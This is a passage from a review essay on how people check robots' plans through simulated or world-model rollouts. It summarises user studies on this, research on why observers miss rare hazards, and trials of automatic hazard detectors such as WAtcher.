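In a larger experiment with household robots, *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. For each prediction, people saw an image of the scene and a video. The video showed either a static three-dimensional scan of the scene from several angles or the robot carrying out the plan in a simulator.

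In two of the five scenarios, the robot could complete every step, and the question was whether it would end up with the right result, such as blocks stacked in the requested order. In the other three, the plan broke a precondition, something that must be true before a step can begin. In one of these, a one-armed robot picked up a mug and then tried to open the fridge.

People predicted more accurately with the simulation in both cases, but the improvement was statistically significant only for broken preconditions, where accuracy rose by up to 18%. The simulator could also display an error message in those cases, so some viewers may have read the answer instead of working it out from the robot's movements.

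Still, the mug example points to an advantage of watching a plan. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people overlook the problem because a person with two hands could hold the mug and open the door. A reviewer might likewise assume that the kettle robot will pause if someone stretches out a leg, because a person would, and a rollout could correct that assumption.

PerceptTwin builds its simulator from a map of the objects in the room. A language model decides which actions each object allows, and hand-written rules stop the robot from taking a step whose preconditions are not met. A learned world model has no such rules. If it is biased toward showing actions succeed, it may show a fridge door opening for a robot with no free hand, so it might not correct the fault in the plan.

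The human experiment also did not test hazards. PerceptTwin uses a separate language model to check for hazards by reading a text summary of what changed in the simulation. In trials of a plan to prepare vegetables, this model intervened seven times over unsafe use of a knife near a person. A person watching the simulation would miss some of the changes in the summary, such as slicing, because the simulator records them only as text.

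Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, varied how much of the plan people could see. Thirty-five people gave a two-armed robot written instructions for simple kitchen tasks, such as clearing cups into a box. Each person tried three versions of the interface:

- The plan was hidden, and people could change it only by rewriting their instructions.
- People could see the main steps but could not edit them.
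- People could see and edit every step, down to the positions of the robot's hands.

All three versions let people play the plan in a physics simulator before the real robot moved, so the experiment compares ways of showing a plan and does not test the effect of simulation itself. The full version raised average ratings of control from 3.15 to 3.50 and of transparency from 4.34 to 4.77, compared with the version that hid the plan. It also raised workload ratings to 37.9, from 29.9 when only the main steps were visible. Task success did not differ significantly among the three versions.

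People therefore felt they understood the robot better but did not get measurably better results from it. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had 35 participants and its planner could produce different plans from similar instructions. It did not measure how many faulty plans people noticed, so it provides little evidence about hazard detection either way.

### Pictures of what the agent expected

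PerceptTwin and SHRIMP both used conventional simulators. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed people pictures from a learned world model. Their agent was a version of DreamerV3 that made fictional coffee recipes in a simple two-dimensional kitchen. To explain a mistake, the method works as follows:

1. Take the action that the user wanted the agent to choose.
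2. Use the ordinary world model to predict the scene that would have followed.
3. Use a "reverse" world model, trained on the same recordings in backwards order, to predict the scene that should have come before it.
4. Decode that earlier scene into a picture, to show the user what the agent needed to see in order to choose the desired action.

Seventy people watched four videos in which an agent failed because the researchers had changed something in its kitchen. They identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video, and one of the two groups also saw the world model's picture beside each snapshot.

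| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures more than doubled accuracy, and both groups took about the same time, a little over three and a half minutes per failure. So people with no training in AI can get useful information from a world model's decoded images.

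But the task was easier than hazard review. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single kitchen that never changed, so that any change would confuse it. The world model had learned the same kitchen, and its pictures probably showed something close to the original arrangement, so finding the cause was much like comparing two photographs of a room. A robot trained in hundreds of kitchens would not have learned any single arrangement. The participants also knew that each agent had failed, whereas a hazard reviewer must first decide whether anything is wrong.

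People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system and a lower workload. More trust is not clearly a good outcome here, because both groups had just watched the agents fail four times.

### Checking rules instead of futures

A reviewer could also check the rules that a robot has to follow, and so avoid the problem of hazards that appear in only a few rollouts. In signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that hold over time, a rule for the kettle robot might be

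```
G[0,3] (distance ≥ 30)  and  F[0,3] (kettle on table)
```

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". The kettle must therefore stay at least 30 cm from the person throughout the next three seconds and reach the table at some point in that time. If the robot obeys the rule, the rule covers every plan, including those nobody has watched.

People are poor at judging whether such rules are sufficient. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on a simple grid game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed a loss or were impossible to obey.

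The average score was 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one plan that would win, instead of looking for any plan that would lose. A rollout reviewer who approves a plan after watching one clip that goes well makes the same mistake.

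Participants were only very slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 who knew formal methods, the field that uses such rules, were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with the field tended to score somewhat higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

Siu and colleagues presented some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. The researchers propose showing example runs beside the rules, and asking people to pick the valid rule set from several instead of judging a single one. For a kettle robot, the example runs could be rollouts, preferably ones that obey the rules and still end badly.

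Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to real robots, because all the participants were new to the task and mistakes had little consequence for them. A trained inspector might do better, but that needs testing.

### Labelling imagined behaviour: ReQueST

In the experiments above, people judge each plan, prediction or rule themselves. ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") needs far fewer human judgements. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). A person labels a limited number of imagined clips, and a reward model, which is a network that scores behaviour, learns from those labels and then judges all later plans. The hypothetical arrangement in the SmartVault argument is similar.

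The method chooses the clips deliberately. With τ for a sequence of states and actions, it looks for the one that maximises

```
J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)
```

Here p(τ) is how likely the learned models consider the sequence, J measures how useful a label for it would be, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is zero, the clip may be incomprehensible. If λ is very high, the clip will show only ordinary events. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces a different kind of clip:

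- **Most uncertain:** several reward models disagree about how good the behaviour is.
- **Highest predicted reward:** the reward model rates the behaviour as excellent, so a person can catch it if it is actually bad.
- **Lowest predicted reward:** the reward model rates the behaviour as terrible, which adds examples of danger to the training data.
- **Most novel:** the behaviour is unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

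Clips with the highest predicted reward are particularly useful because a planner tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. If the reward model gives its best score to a route that spills water, the person sees the spill and corrects the score. This can fix a mistake in the reward model, but it doesn't help if the world model leaves the spill out of the clip.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users that always gave the correct label. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

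Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried it with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain red blocks. The work went as follows:

1. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings.
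2. A contractor spent eight hours labelling 500 clips that the world model had generated from random actions. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good each moment was.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the curves and used it to generate 200 more clips, half with very high predicted reward and half with very low.
4. A contractor labelled those in two hours, and the researchers trained the reward model again.
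5. In use, the agent imagined 128 random plans of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the plan with the best score, and then planned again.

This produced between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the version of the cliff-edge arena. Most of the remaining events were falls by the contractors while they recorded the training data. The agent ate two of the three apples on average.

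Labelling 700 clips in ten hours took about 51 seconds per clip, although each clip covered less than a second of play. At that rate, reviewing the 1,280 kettle rollouts behind a single decision would take about 18 hours. Drawing a curve takes longer than flagging a hazard, but labelling in advance saves the most time, because nobody has to watch rollouts while the robot waits once the reward model has learned from the labels.

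In the experiment most useful for hazard review, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new labels. This made no significant difference to how safely the agent behaved, probably because the contractors gave low scores to being near the edge as well as to falling off it, so the clips didn't need to show a fall.

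A reviewer of the kettle clips could do the same by giving a low score to any clip in which the kettle passes close to someone's knees, even if the model never generates a spill. This works when the clip shows the danger approaching. It would not help with a loose lid, because the clip would look safe until the water came out.

The experiment shows that labels from real people can make an agent safer. The researchers did not report how many unsafe situations the contractors overlooked, and because they told the contractors which situations counted as unsafe, the experiment gives no evidence about hazards that nobody had listed.

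In later experiments with people, PerceptTwin and SHRIMP had participants check plans in conventional simulators, and Singh and colleagues used a learned model's images to explain failures that had already happened.

### How the designs differ

| Experiment | Who took part | What was wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | 65 game players with no AI training | Ten natural faults, nine of them exaggerated | Share of faults found, share of reports that were correct |
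| Gauthier and colleagues | 93 people | Failures that the researchers designed | Correct predictions of success or failure |
| Schroder and colleagues | 35 people, mostly new to robots | No fixed set of faults | Control, transparency, workload, task success |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 online participants | One planted change in each of four scenes | Correct diagnoses, trust, workload |
| Siu and colleagues | 62 people, 13 familiar with formal methods | Half of the rule sets were invalid | Correct judgements, confidence |
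| Rahtz and colleagues | Paid contractors | Falls and contact with blocks | The agent's safety, not the labellers' misses |

Only Khanna and colleagues had people search a learned model's predictions for a known number of faults, so theirs is the only miss rate here from a task close to the reviewer's. But the faults were prediction errors, so a correct prediction of a dangerous plan would not have counted as one.

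Problems were also far more common in these experiments than they would be in real use. Every decision in the Tug of War experiment contained faults, every agent in Singh's videos failed, and half of Siu's rule sets were invalid. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the kettle reviewer could do worse than these participants.

The experiments also gave people different amounts of time, but none required them to stop a robot within seconds. People had up to 40 minutes for each Tug of War decision and up to 10 minutes to plan each SHRIMP task, while Singh's participants set their own pace.

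Ratings of trust, transparency or confidence cannot fill these gaps. In SHRIMP, transparency ratings rose without a measurable improvement in results, and in Siu's experiment, confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. A reviewer who is sure that a plan is safe may be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

Planted faults let researchers count what people miss, but they may be easier to see than natural ones. Researchers could instead start from recordings in which a robot actually spilled water or hit something. They could replay the same actions in a world model, mix the resulting rollouts with many safe ones and give them to reviewers. They would know from the recordings which plans were dangerous, so they could check whether each missed hazard was absent from the rollout or overlooked by the reviewer.

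## Evidence on what observers miss and on workload

A reviewer of the kettle robot would mostly watch safe clips, and people who rarely see a hazard miss more of the hazards that do appear. The evidence comes from studies of people looking for tumours in scans, weapons in luggage, letters on a screen and patterns in charts. A few experiments used short road videos, which are the closest match to rollouts. The effect of rarity is the finding most likely to apply to rollouts, because it appears in nearly all of these tasks, among professionals as well as students.

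### Rare hazards

Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in many kinds of search rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare.

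The best evidence on professionals comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the cases that the 14 radiologists read during that period contained cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing that it was an experiment. Half of these cases contained cancer, and the six missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed, and seven of the 15 were found by all six, so the missed cancers were visible.

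The laboratory and the hospital differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory harmed no patient, so the radiologists may have been more willing to risk one there. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder with real patients. The hospital's rate of about 1% is close to the 0.9% in the kettle example.

The road videos suggest that even a very dangerous event may not always stand out. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched dashboard clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each one needed an immediate response. In the first experiment, 16 people got feedback after each clip. When hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, the miss rate rose by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards. For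 the most dangerous quarter, it rose by 12 points and at least doubled.

Some of those misses happened because drivers pressed the wrong answer by accident. When drivers could correct their answers, the rise for the most dangerous quarter shrank to 6 points, which could have been due to chance. An "undo" button would therefore be an easy way to reduce such misses in any review tool, though Chen and Howe note that it doesn't remove the effect in difficult searches. A three-second rollout is also much longer than these clips, and a reviewer can replay it.

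Prevalence seems to matter for each type of hazard separately. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the main result, that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A hazard that rare would appear in fewer than two of 1,280 kettle rollouts. A sleeve catching on the kettle's handle could easily be that rare, even if the reviewer sees many spills.

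### Reluctance to report a hazard

People can miss a hazard because they can't tell it from a safe case, or because they are reluctant to report anything. Signal detection theory separates the two:

```
d' = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −( z(H) + z(F) ) / 2
```

H is the share of hazards a person reports, F is the share of safe cases the person wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person with a higher d' is better at telling hazards from safe cases, and a person with a higher c is more reluctant to report.

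In the mammogram experiment, H was 0.88 and F was 0.27 when cancers were common, so d' was 1.79 and c was −0.28. When cancers were rare, H was 0.70 and F was 0.20, so d' was 1.37 and c was 0.16. The radiologists became more reluctant to report cancer, and they may also have become worse at distinguishing cancers from normal cases. Caruso and colleagues describe the change across the wider literature as mainly an increase in reluctance.

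Feedback seems to strengthen this reluctance. When people learn after each case that "no target" was the right answer, they come to expect no target. Song and Wolfe measured how dangerous a clip had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for drivers to call it a hazard half the time. The rarity of hazards raised that level by 0.30 with feedback and by 0.13 without it.

The reviewer of a robot's plans would get lopsided feedback by default. The robot carries out the plans the reviewer approves, usually without harm. It never runs the plans the reviewer stops, so the reviewer doesn't find out whether they were dangerous. Both facts would probably push the reviewer towards approving more plans.

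False alarms also rule out safe plans. If a reviewer wrongly flags 20% of safe rollouts, as the radiologists did with safe mammograms, and a single flag rules out a plan, the chance that a safe plan gets through all 20 of its rollouts is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. The robot would hardly ever move. A spill is probably easier to recognise than a tumour, but even a reviewer who flagged only 2% of safe rollouts would reject about a third of safe plans. A flagged rollout should therefore be checked again before the plan is rejected.

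### Hazards that nobody told the reviewer to expect

People who concentrate on one thing can fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 study by Drew and colleagues, radiologists searched for nodules in stacks of lung scans that had a picture of a gorilla inserted into a few slices. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it. None of the novices did, so expertise helped a little, but the paper also presents evidence that it can make the problem worse.

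*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether each scene was safe to drive in. One photograph contained an unexpected person. About 10% of participants did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not report an adult or a child standing beside it. This task is closer to hazard review than the lung scans with the gorilla, because participants were looking for hazards when they missed these people. The gorilla was harmless, and radiologists had no reason to look for it.

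Summary charts have the same problem. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) showed online participants series of seven scatterplots and asked which way the blue crosses sloped in most of them. In two of the series, the green circles in one plot formed an obvious dinosaur. Another group saw the same plots and looked for "anything unusual".

| Time per plot | Judged the crosses: missed the dinosaur | Looked for anything unusual: missed the dinosaur |
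|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 of 15 | 5 of 20 |
| 2.5 seconds | 11 of 18 | 2 of 19 |

Some people who said they saw the dinosaur also said they saw a gorilla, although no gorilla appeared, so the real miss rates may be higher. Boger and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of the basketball video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through the game. Viewers who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it. A record of where a reviewer looked is therefore poor evidence of what the reviewer noticed.

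Having specific questions to answer can also keep people from plotting their data. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. The two measures formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted against each other. One group had three hypotheses to test, and the other only had to say what they concluded from the data. Among the 33 students in the comparison, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high without the hypotheses. Many students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because the tests didn't require it. *The data-hypothesis conversation* reports a criticism that the design merely distracted people on purpose. This criticism weakens the study as evidence about how scientists make discoveries, but a reviewer with a list of hazards to check would be distracted in much the same way.

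Even when people know to look for something else, a broad description is harder to search for than a specific one. In *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for specific pictures they had memorised and for anything in certain broad categories. When the broad targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) uses the same type of task, with categories such as "animals" or "cars", and describes the errors as persistent. For someone reviewing rollouts, "water on the person's lap" is a specific target like the memorised pictures, but "anything that could hurt someone" is broader than any category in these experiments, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of such hazards.

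### A second hazard in the same clip

Finding one target makes people more likely to miss another in the same image. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on this effect in radiology and, more recently, in laboratory experiments. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* sets out three explanations: people feel satisfied and stop early, they keep looking for more of what they just found, or the first find uses up attention needed for the second. Tests of early stopping have had mixed results, but *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports new evidence for it from a task in which people searched woodland photographs for faint faces.

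The raw figures can make the effect look larger than it is. In *Great expectations*, two groups found both targets on 53% and 56% of the trials that had two. But someone who finds any single target 75% of the time would find both 56% of the time even if finding one had no effect on finding the other, since 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The evidence for the effect comes from comparisons with images that contain one target.

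When a reviewer simply vetoes a plan, missing a second hazard does no harm, because the first has already ruled out the plan. A missed hazard becomes dangerous if someone repairs the plan instead. Suppose a reviewer notices that the kettle passes too low but misses that the robot also drags a cable across the floor. If a designer raises the kettle's path without asking for another review, the repaired plan will still include dragging the cable. Reviewers should therefore treat a repaired plan as a new one and watch its rollouts from the beginning.

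### Long watches

People also tend to miss more the longer they keep watch. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals as their shifts went on. In laboratory versions of the task, the decline often begins within the first half hour. The kettle reviewer would need more than twice that long to watch the 64 minutes of video behind one decision.

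How far this carries over depends on the display. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic experiments on vigilance used brief signals, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The six radiologists in the mammogram experiment read their 100 cases over about three hours and still missed only 12% of the cancers, although the researchers did not report whether misses increased towards the end. A rollout that plays once and disappears is more like the brief signals. Stills, or clips that loop until the reviewer answers, are more like a scan and are probably safer for long sessions.

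Breaks generally restore some of observers' lost ability to detect targets. They cause little disruption if the team reviews typical situations in advance, but a robot that needs approval has to wait until the break ends.

### Patterns that are not there

Reviewers who explore many charts will also find patterns that mean nothing. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had people explore artificial datasets whose true patterns were known. More than 60% of the insights they reported were false. Sarma et al. (2024) point out that those participants had to report any reliable observation, and that the rate was about 20% in a study with specific tasks. In their own experiment, reported in *Odds and insights*, some ways of displaying uncertainty reduced false discoveries, but by less than a standard statistical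 correction would.

This could happen with the kettle robot's 64 plans. Suppose every plan has the same 5% risk of a spill, and the robot makes 20 rollouts of each. By chance, about 23 plans will have no spills and about five will have three or more. A reviewer who compares the plans will naturally look for something the five have in common, such as a high route, and may well find it.

The usual protection is to test the pattern on new data. Zgraggen and colleagues found that a statistical method that counts every comparison a person makes can protect about as well as testing on a separate dataset. New data is easy to get from a world model, so the reviewer can ask for 20 more rollouts of each suspect plan and see whether the spills return. This test exposes patterns that arose by chance, but it won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

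### Flat maps of latent states

Designers often draw flat maps like VISITOR's with t-SNE or UMAP, which take long lists of numbers such as latent states as input. No flat map can preserve all the distances between these states. At most three points on a page can be equally far apart, while thousands can be in a space with thousands of dimensions. If 20 rollouts all differ equally from one another, the map has to draw some pairs closer together than others, and the reviewer may see groups that don't exist.

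Both methods can also hide an unusual rollout. UMAP first gives each pair of points a link with a strength of

```
w(i, j) = exp( −max(0, d(i, j) − ρ[i]) / σ[i] )
```

where d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j, ρ[i] is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ[i] is a scale that the software sets separately for each point. The link to the nearest neighbour always has a strength of exp(0) = 1. Suppose a safe rollout's nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, and the only rollout with a spill is 10 units from its own. Both links have full strength, so the map may draw the spill close to the safe rollouts, although it is ten times as isolated.

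t-SNE has a similar effect, because it adjusts the scale around each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The sizes of groups on these maps, and the gaps between them, are therefore unreliable guides to real differences. A designer can compute each rollout's distance from its nearest neighbour before drawing the map and use it to colour the dots. This restores the information about isolation, provided that the latent state registers the spill at all.

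### Measuring workload

A display that helps people find hazards may also exhaust them, so researchers try to measure workload. They most often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. Many studies simply average the six ratings. A kettle reviewer who gave ratings of 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 40 would have a workload score of 55.

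Other workload measures don't depend on people's opinions of their own effort. Response time is the simplest, but a fast answer can mean an easy task or a careless search. A secondary task measures spare attention. The reviewer presses a key whenever a tone sounds while watching the clips, and slower presses suggest that the clips are taking more attention. The tones may cause misses, so this method should be used only in trials of a display, not in real reviews.

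Studies of visual tools for agents have mostly relied on questionnaires and sometimes on timing. In SHRIMP and the Tug of War experiment, workload ratings did not correspond to how well people performed. A low workload rating therefore doesn't prove that a display works, since a reviewer who has stopped looking carefully would also report little effort.

### What a fixed review budget leaves unseen

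Few teams could spend 64 minutes on each decision. The table shows what happens if the reviewer instead watches a random selection of the 1,280 clips and notices 70% of the hazards in them, the same share of cancers that the radiologists noticed when cancers were rare.

| Time for review | Clips watched | Clips left unseen | Chance of noticing a hazard if 12 clips contain one | Chance if only one clip does |
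|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 99.2% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | 20 | 98.4% | 12% | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 92.2% | 49% | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 76.6% | 88% | 16% |
| 64 minutes | 1,280 | 0% | Nearly 100% | 70% |

With five minutes, the reviewer has about an even chance of noticing any of the 12 spills. A reviewer with only one minute would do better to watch only the 20 rollouts of the plan the robot is about to carry out.

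These times include no time to think about the clips after watching them. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that a still image contained no target. At that pace, 1,280 clips would take 4.8 hours. Playing several clips side by side would shorten the viewing but divide the reviewer's attention.

### Planted hazards and second readers

If people miss hazards because hazards are rare, one remedy is to add artificial ones. Airports already use software that inserts fictitious weapons into images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Mixing 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary trials improved detection of the real ones, with hardly any false alarms.

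However, when students searched for both T and O and every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The planted targets drew students' attention to similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of each display. Planted spills should therefore help a reviewer notice spills, but they probably would not help the reviewer notice the sleeve on the kettle's handle.

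Planting also takes time. If N clips contain k real hazards, the number of hazardous clips to add for a prevalence of P is

```
m = (P · N − k) / (1 − P)
```

Raising the share of hazardous clips in the kettle example from 0.9% to 10% takes 129 extra clips, or six and a half minutes of viewing, and raising it to 44% takes 984 extra clips, or 49 minutes. Someone also has to make the added clips look like the model's own rollouts, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

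Planting hazards lets the team continuously measure the reviewer's miss rate, at least for the kinds of hazard it plants. Becker and colleagues suggest using such results to tell when a searcher's performance dips and the searcher needs a break.

The main alternative is to add a second reader. This helps only to the extent that the two readers miss different hazards, and in practice they tend to miss the same ones. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a pair of searchers did no better than the better of the two alone, while Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Adding a second reader doubles the hours of review either way.

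Chen and Howe compared the two remedies directly. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched half as many real images, with enough planted targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, and reviewers checked any reports. In the first experiment, the odds were about 9 to 1 that planting raised the share of targets found, 6 to 1 that it raised false alarms, and only about 3 to 1 that it improved people's ability to tell targets from other images. In a second experiment, with shapes more like tumours, there were more hits and more false alarms with planting, but people's ability to tell targets from other images was about the same.

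Chen and Howe concluded that planting targets did not deserve a clinical trial. Each searcher viewed the same number of images in both arrangements, but people with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds in the other arrangement. The extra false alarms might be acceptable for a robot with 63 other plans to choose from, but the extra time is harder to accept if someone is waiting for the robot to act.

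### Checklists, sorted queues and forced choices

A checklist turns a broad search into several specific ones, which people are better at. The gain from the procedure in the Tug of War experiment is some evidence that checklists help, although the extra time may explain part of it. But a list also narrows attention, as the three hypotheses did for Yanai and Lercher's students. A reasonable compromise is to watch the clips once with the list and once for anything unusual, which doubles the viewing time.

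Several other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and those increased false alarms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the explanation that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. If it is right, making a reviewer watch every clip to the end would do little good.

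Software could sort the queue so that the most suspicious clips come first. Suppose this puts nine of the 12 spills in the first 128 clips, which take six and a half minutes to watch. Prevalence is 7% in those clips but only 0.3% in the remaining 1,152, so a reviewer who continues is even more likely to miss the last three spills.

Asking people which item looks most like the target, instead of whether a target is present, may work better. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people pointed to that item on every trial, even when no target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this sharply reduced the prevalence effect. The method would not work for airport screening, because screeners would pick out an item in every bag. Becker and colleagues add that the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the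 item they had picked was a target.

The method is more useful when a robot compares many plans. The reviewer could look at four plans at a time and remove the one that looks most dangerous, without deciding whether it is dangerous. This would leave the robot 48 of the 64 plans to choose from. The reviewer would then have to check the chosen plan in the ordinary way, because a plan can be safer than the others in its group and still be dangerous.

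## Trials of automatic hazard detection from imagined futures

A detector that sorts rollouts before anyone watches them could save a reviewer a lot of time if it rarely misses a hazard. Several recent systems automatically evaluate a robot's imagined futures. Most of them act on the results without human review, so the trials measure how well the detector or the robot performs, not how well a person does with the detector's help.

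### WAtcher: a risk check before each movement

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, added a safety check to a world-action model, the kind of policy that generates video and actions together. For each movement, the system works as follows:

1. The policy takes in the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and proposes 16 commands, which cover about a second.
2. The video part of the policy runs again with those commands held fixed. In two denoising steps, it produces one small picture per camera of the scene at the end of the movement.
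3. A separate network, Safe-Guard, takes in the current images, the imagined pictures, the joint positions and the commands. It gives a risk from 0 to 1 to each command and to the sequence as a whole, and the highest of these 17 numbers becomes the score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the commands. Otherwise it backs away, takes new images and asks the policy for another proposal. In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot.

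The score is the highest of the risk estimates, so one bad command is enough to flag the sequence. If 15 commands each have a risk of 0.05, one has 0.6 and the whole sequence has 0.3, the score is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.35 in the main trials. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that takes 92.

Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain the examples of danger that Safe-Guard needed, so Shan and colleagues made them by altering good demonstrations. For example, they lowered the gripper's target into the table, loosened the grip so that an object slipped, or steered a knife towards a person's hand. They ran each altered sequence, nearly always in simulation, and labelled it by what physically happened. This produced 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

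In 400 simulated trials on four tasks, the policy alone caused a hazard in 108 (27.0%). With Safe-Guard, hazards fell to 43 trials (10.8%), and task success rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.3%. A robot that often backs away will avoid some hazards whichever movements it rejects, so the researchers also tested random rejection at the same rate. In that run of 80 trials, random rejection cut the hazard rate only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard cut it to 10.0%.

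On a real robot arm, the researchers staged three hazards: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the table's edge and an approach deliberately aimed too low. With Safe-Guard, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs, and the robot completed its task in 44 runs instead of 18. Two observers who did not know which version was running counted the hazards. In 60 control runs without the hazard, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. Safe-Guard first needed 258 examples from the real robot, checked by a person. Without them, 25 of the 60 runs still ended in a hazard.

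Some hazards go undetected because the harm occurs after the forecast ends. In a run with an earlier version of Safe-Guard, 39 of 400 trials were still hazardous. The detector missed the danger in 22 of them, and in another 12 an accepted movement caused harm after the one-second forecast ended. For example, a robot might leave a kettle half over the edge of a worktop, and the kettle might fall two seconds later.

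### How much the imagined pictures add

To measure how much imagination helps, Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different pictures of the future. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent on three test sets: a benchmark of 300 questions (100 of them hazardous), a larger set from new scenes, and movements the policy proposed.

| Future pictures that Safe-Guard receives | 300-question benchmark | New scenes | Policy's own proposals |
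|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the current images | 92.0 | 84.9 | 80.2 |
| Those the policy generates while choosing its own action | 92.8 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Those imagined for the proposed commands | 95.7 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| The true result, from a simulator | 97.9 | 93.6 | 89.9 |

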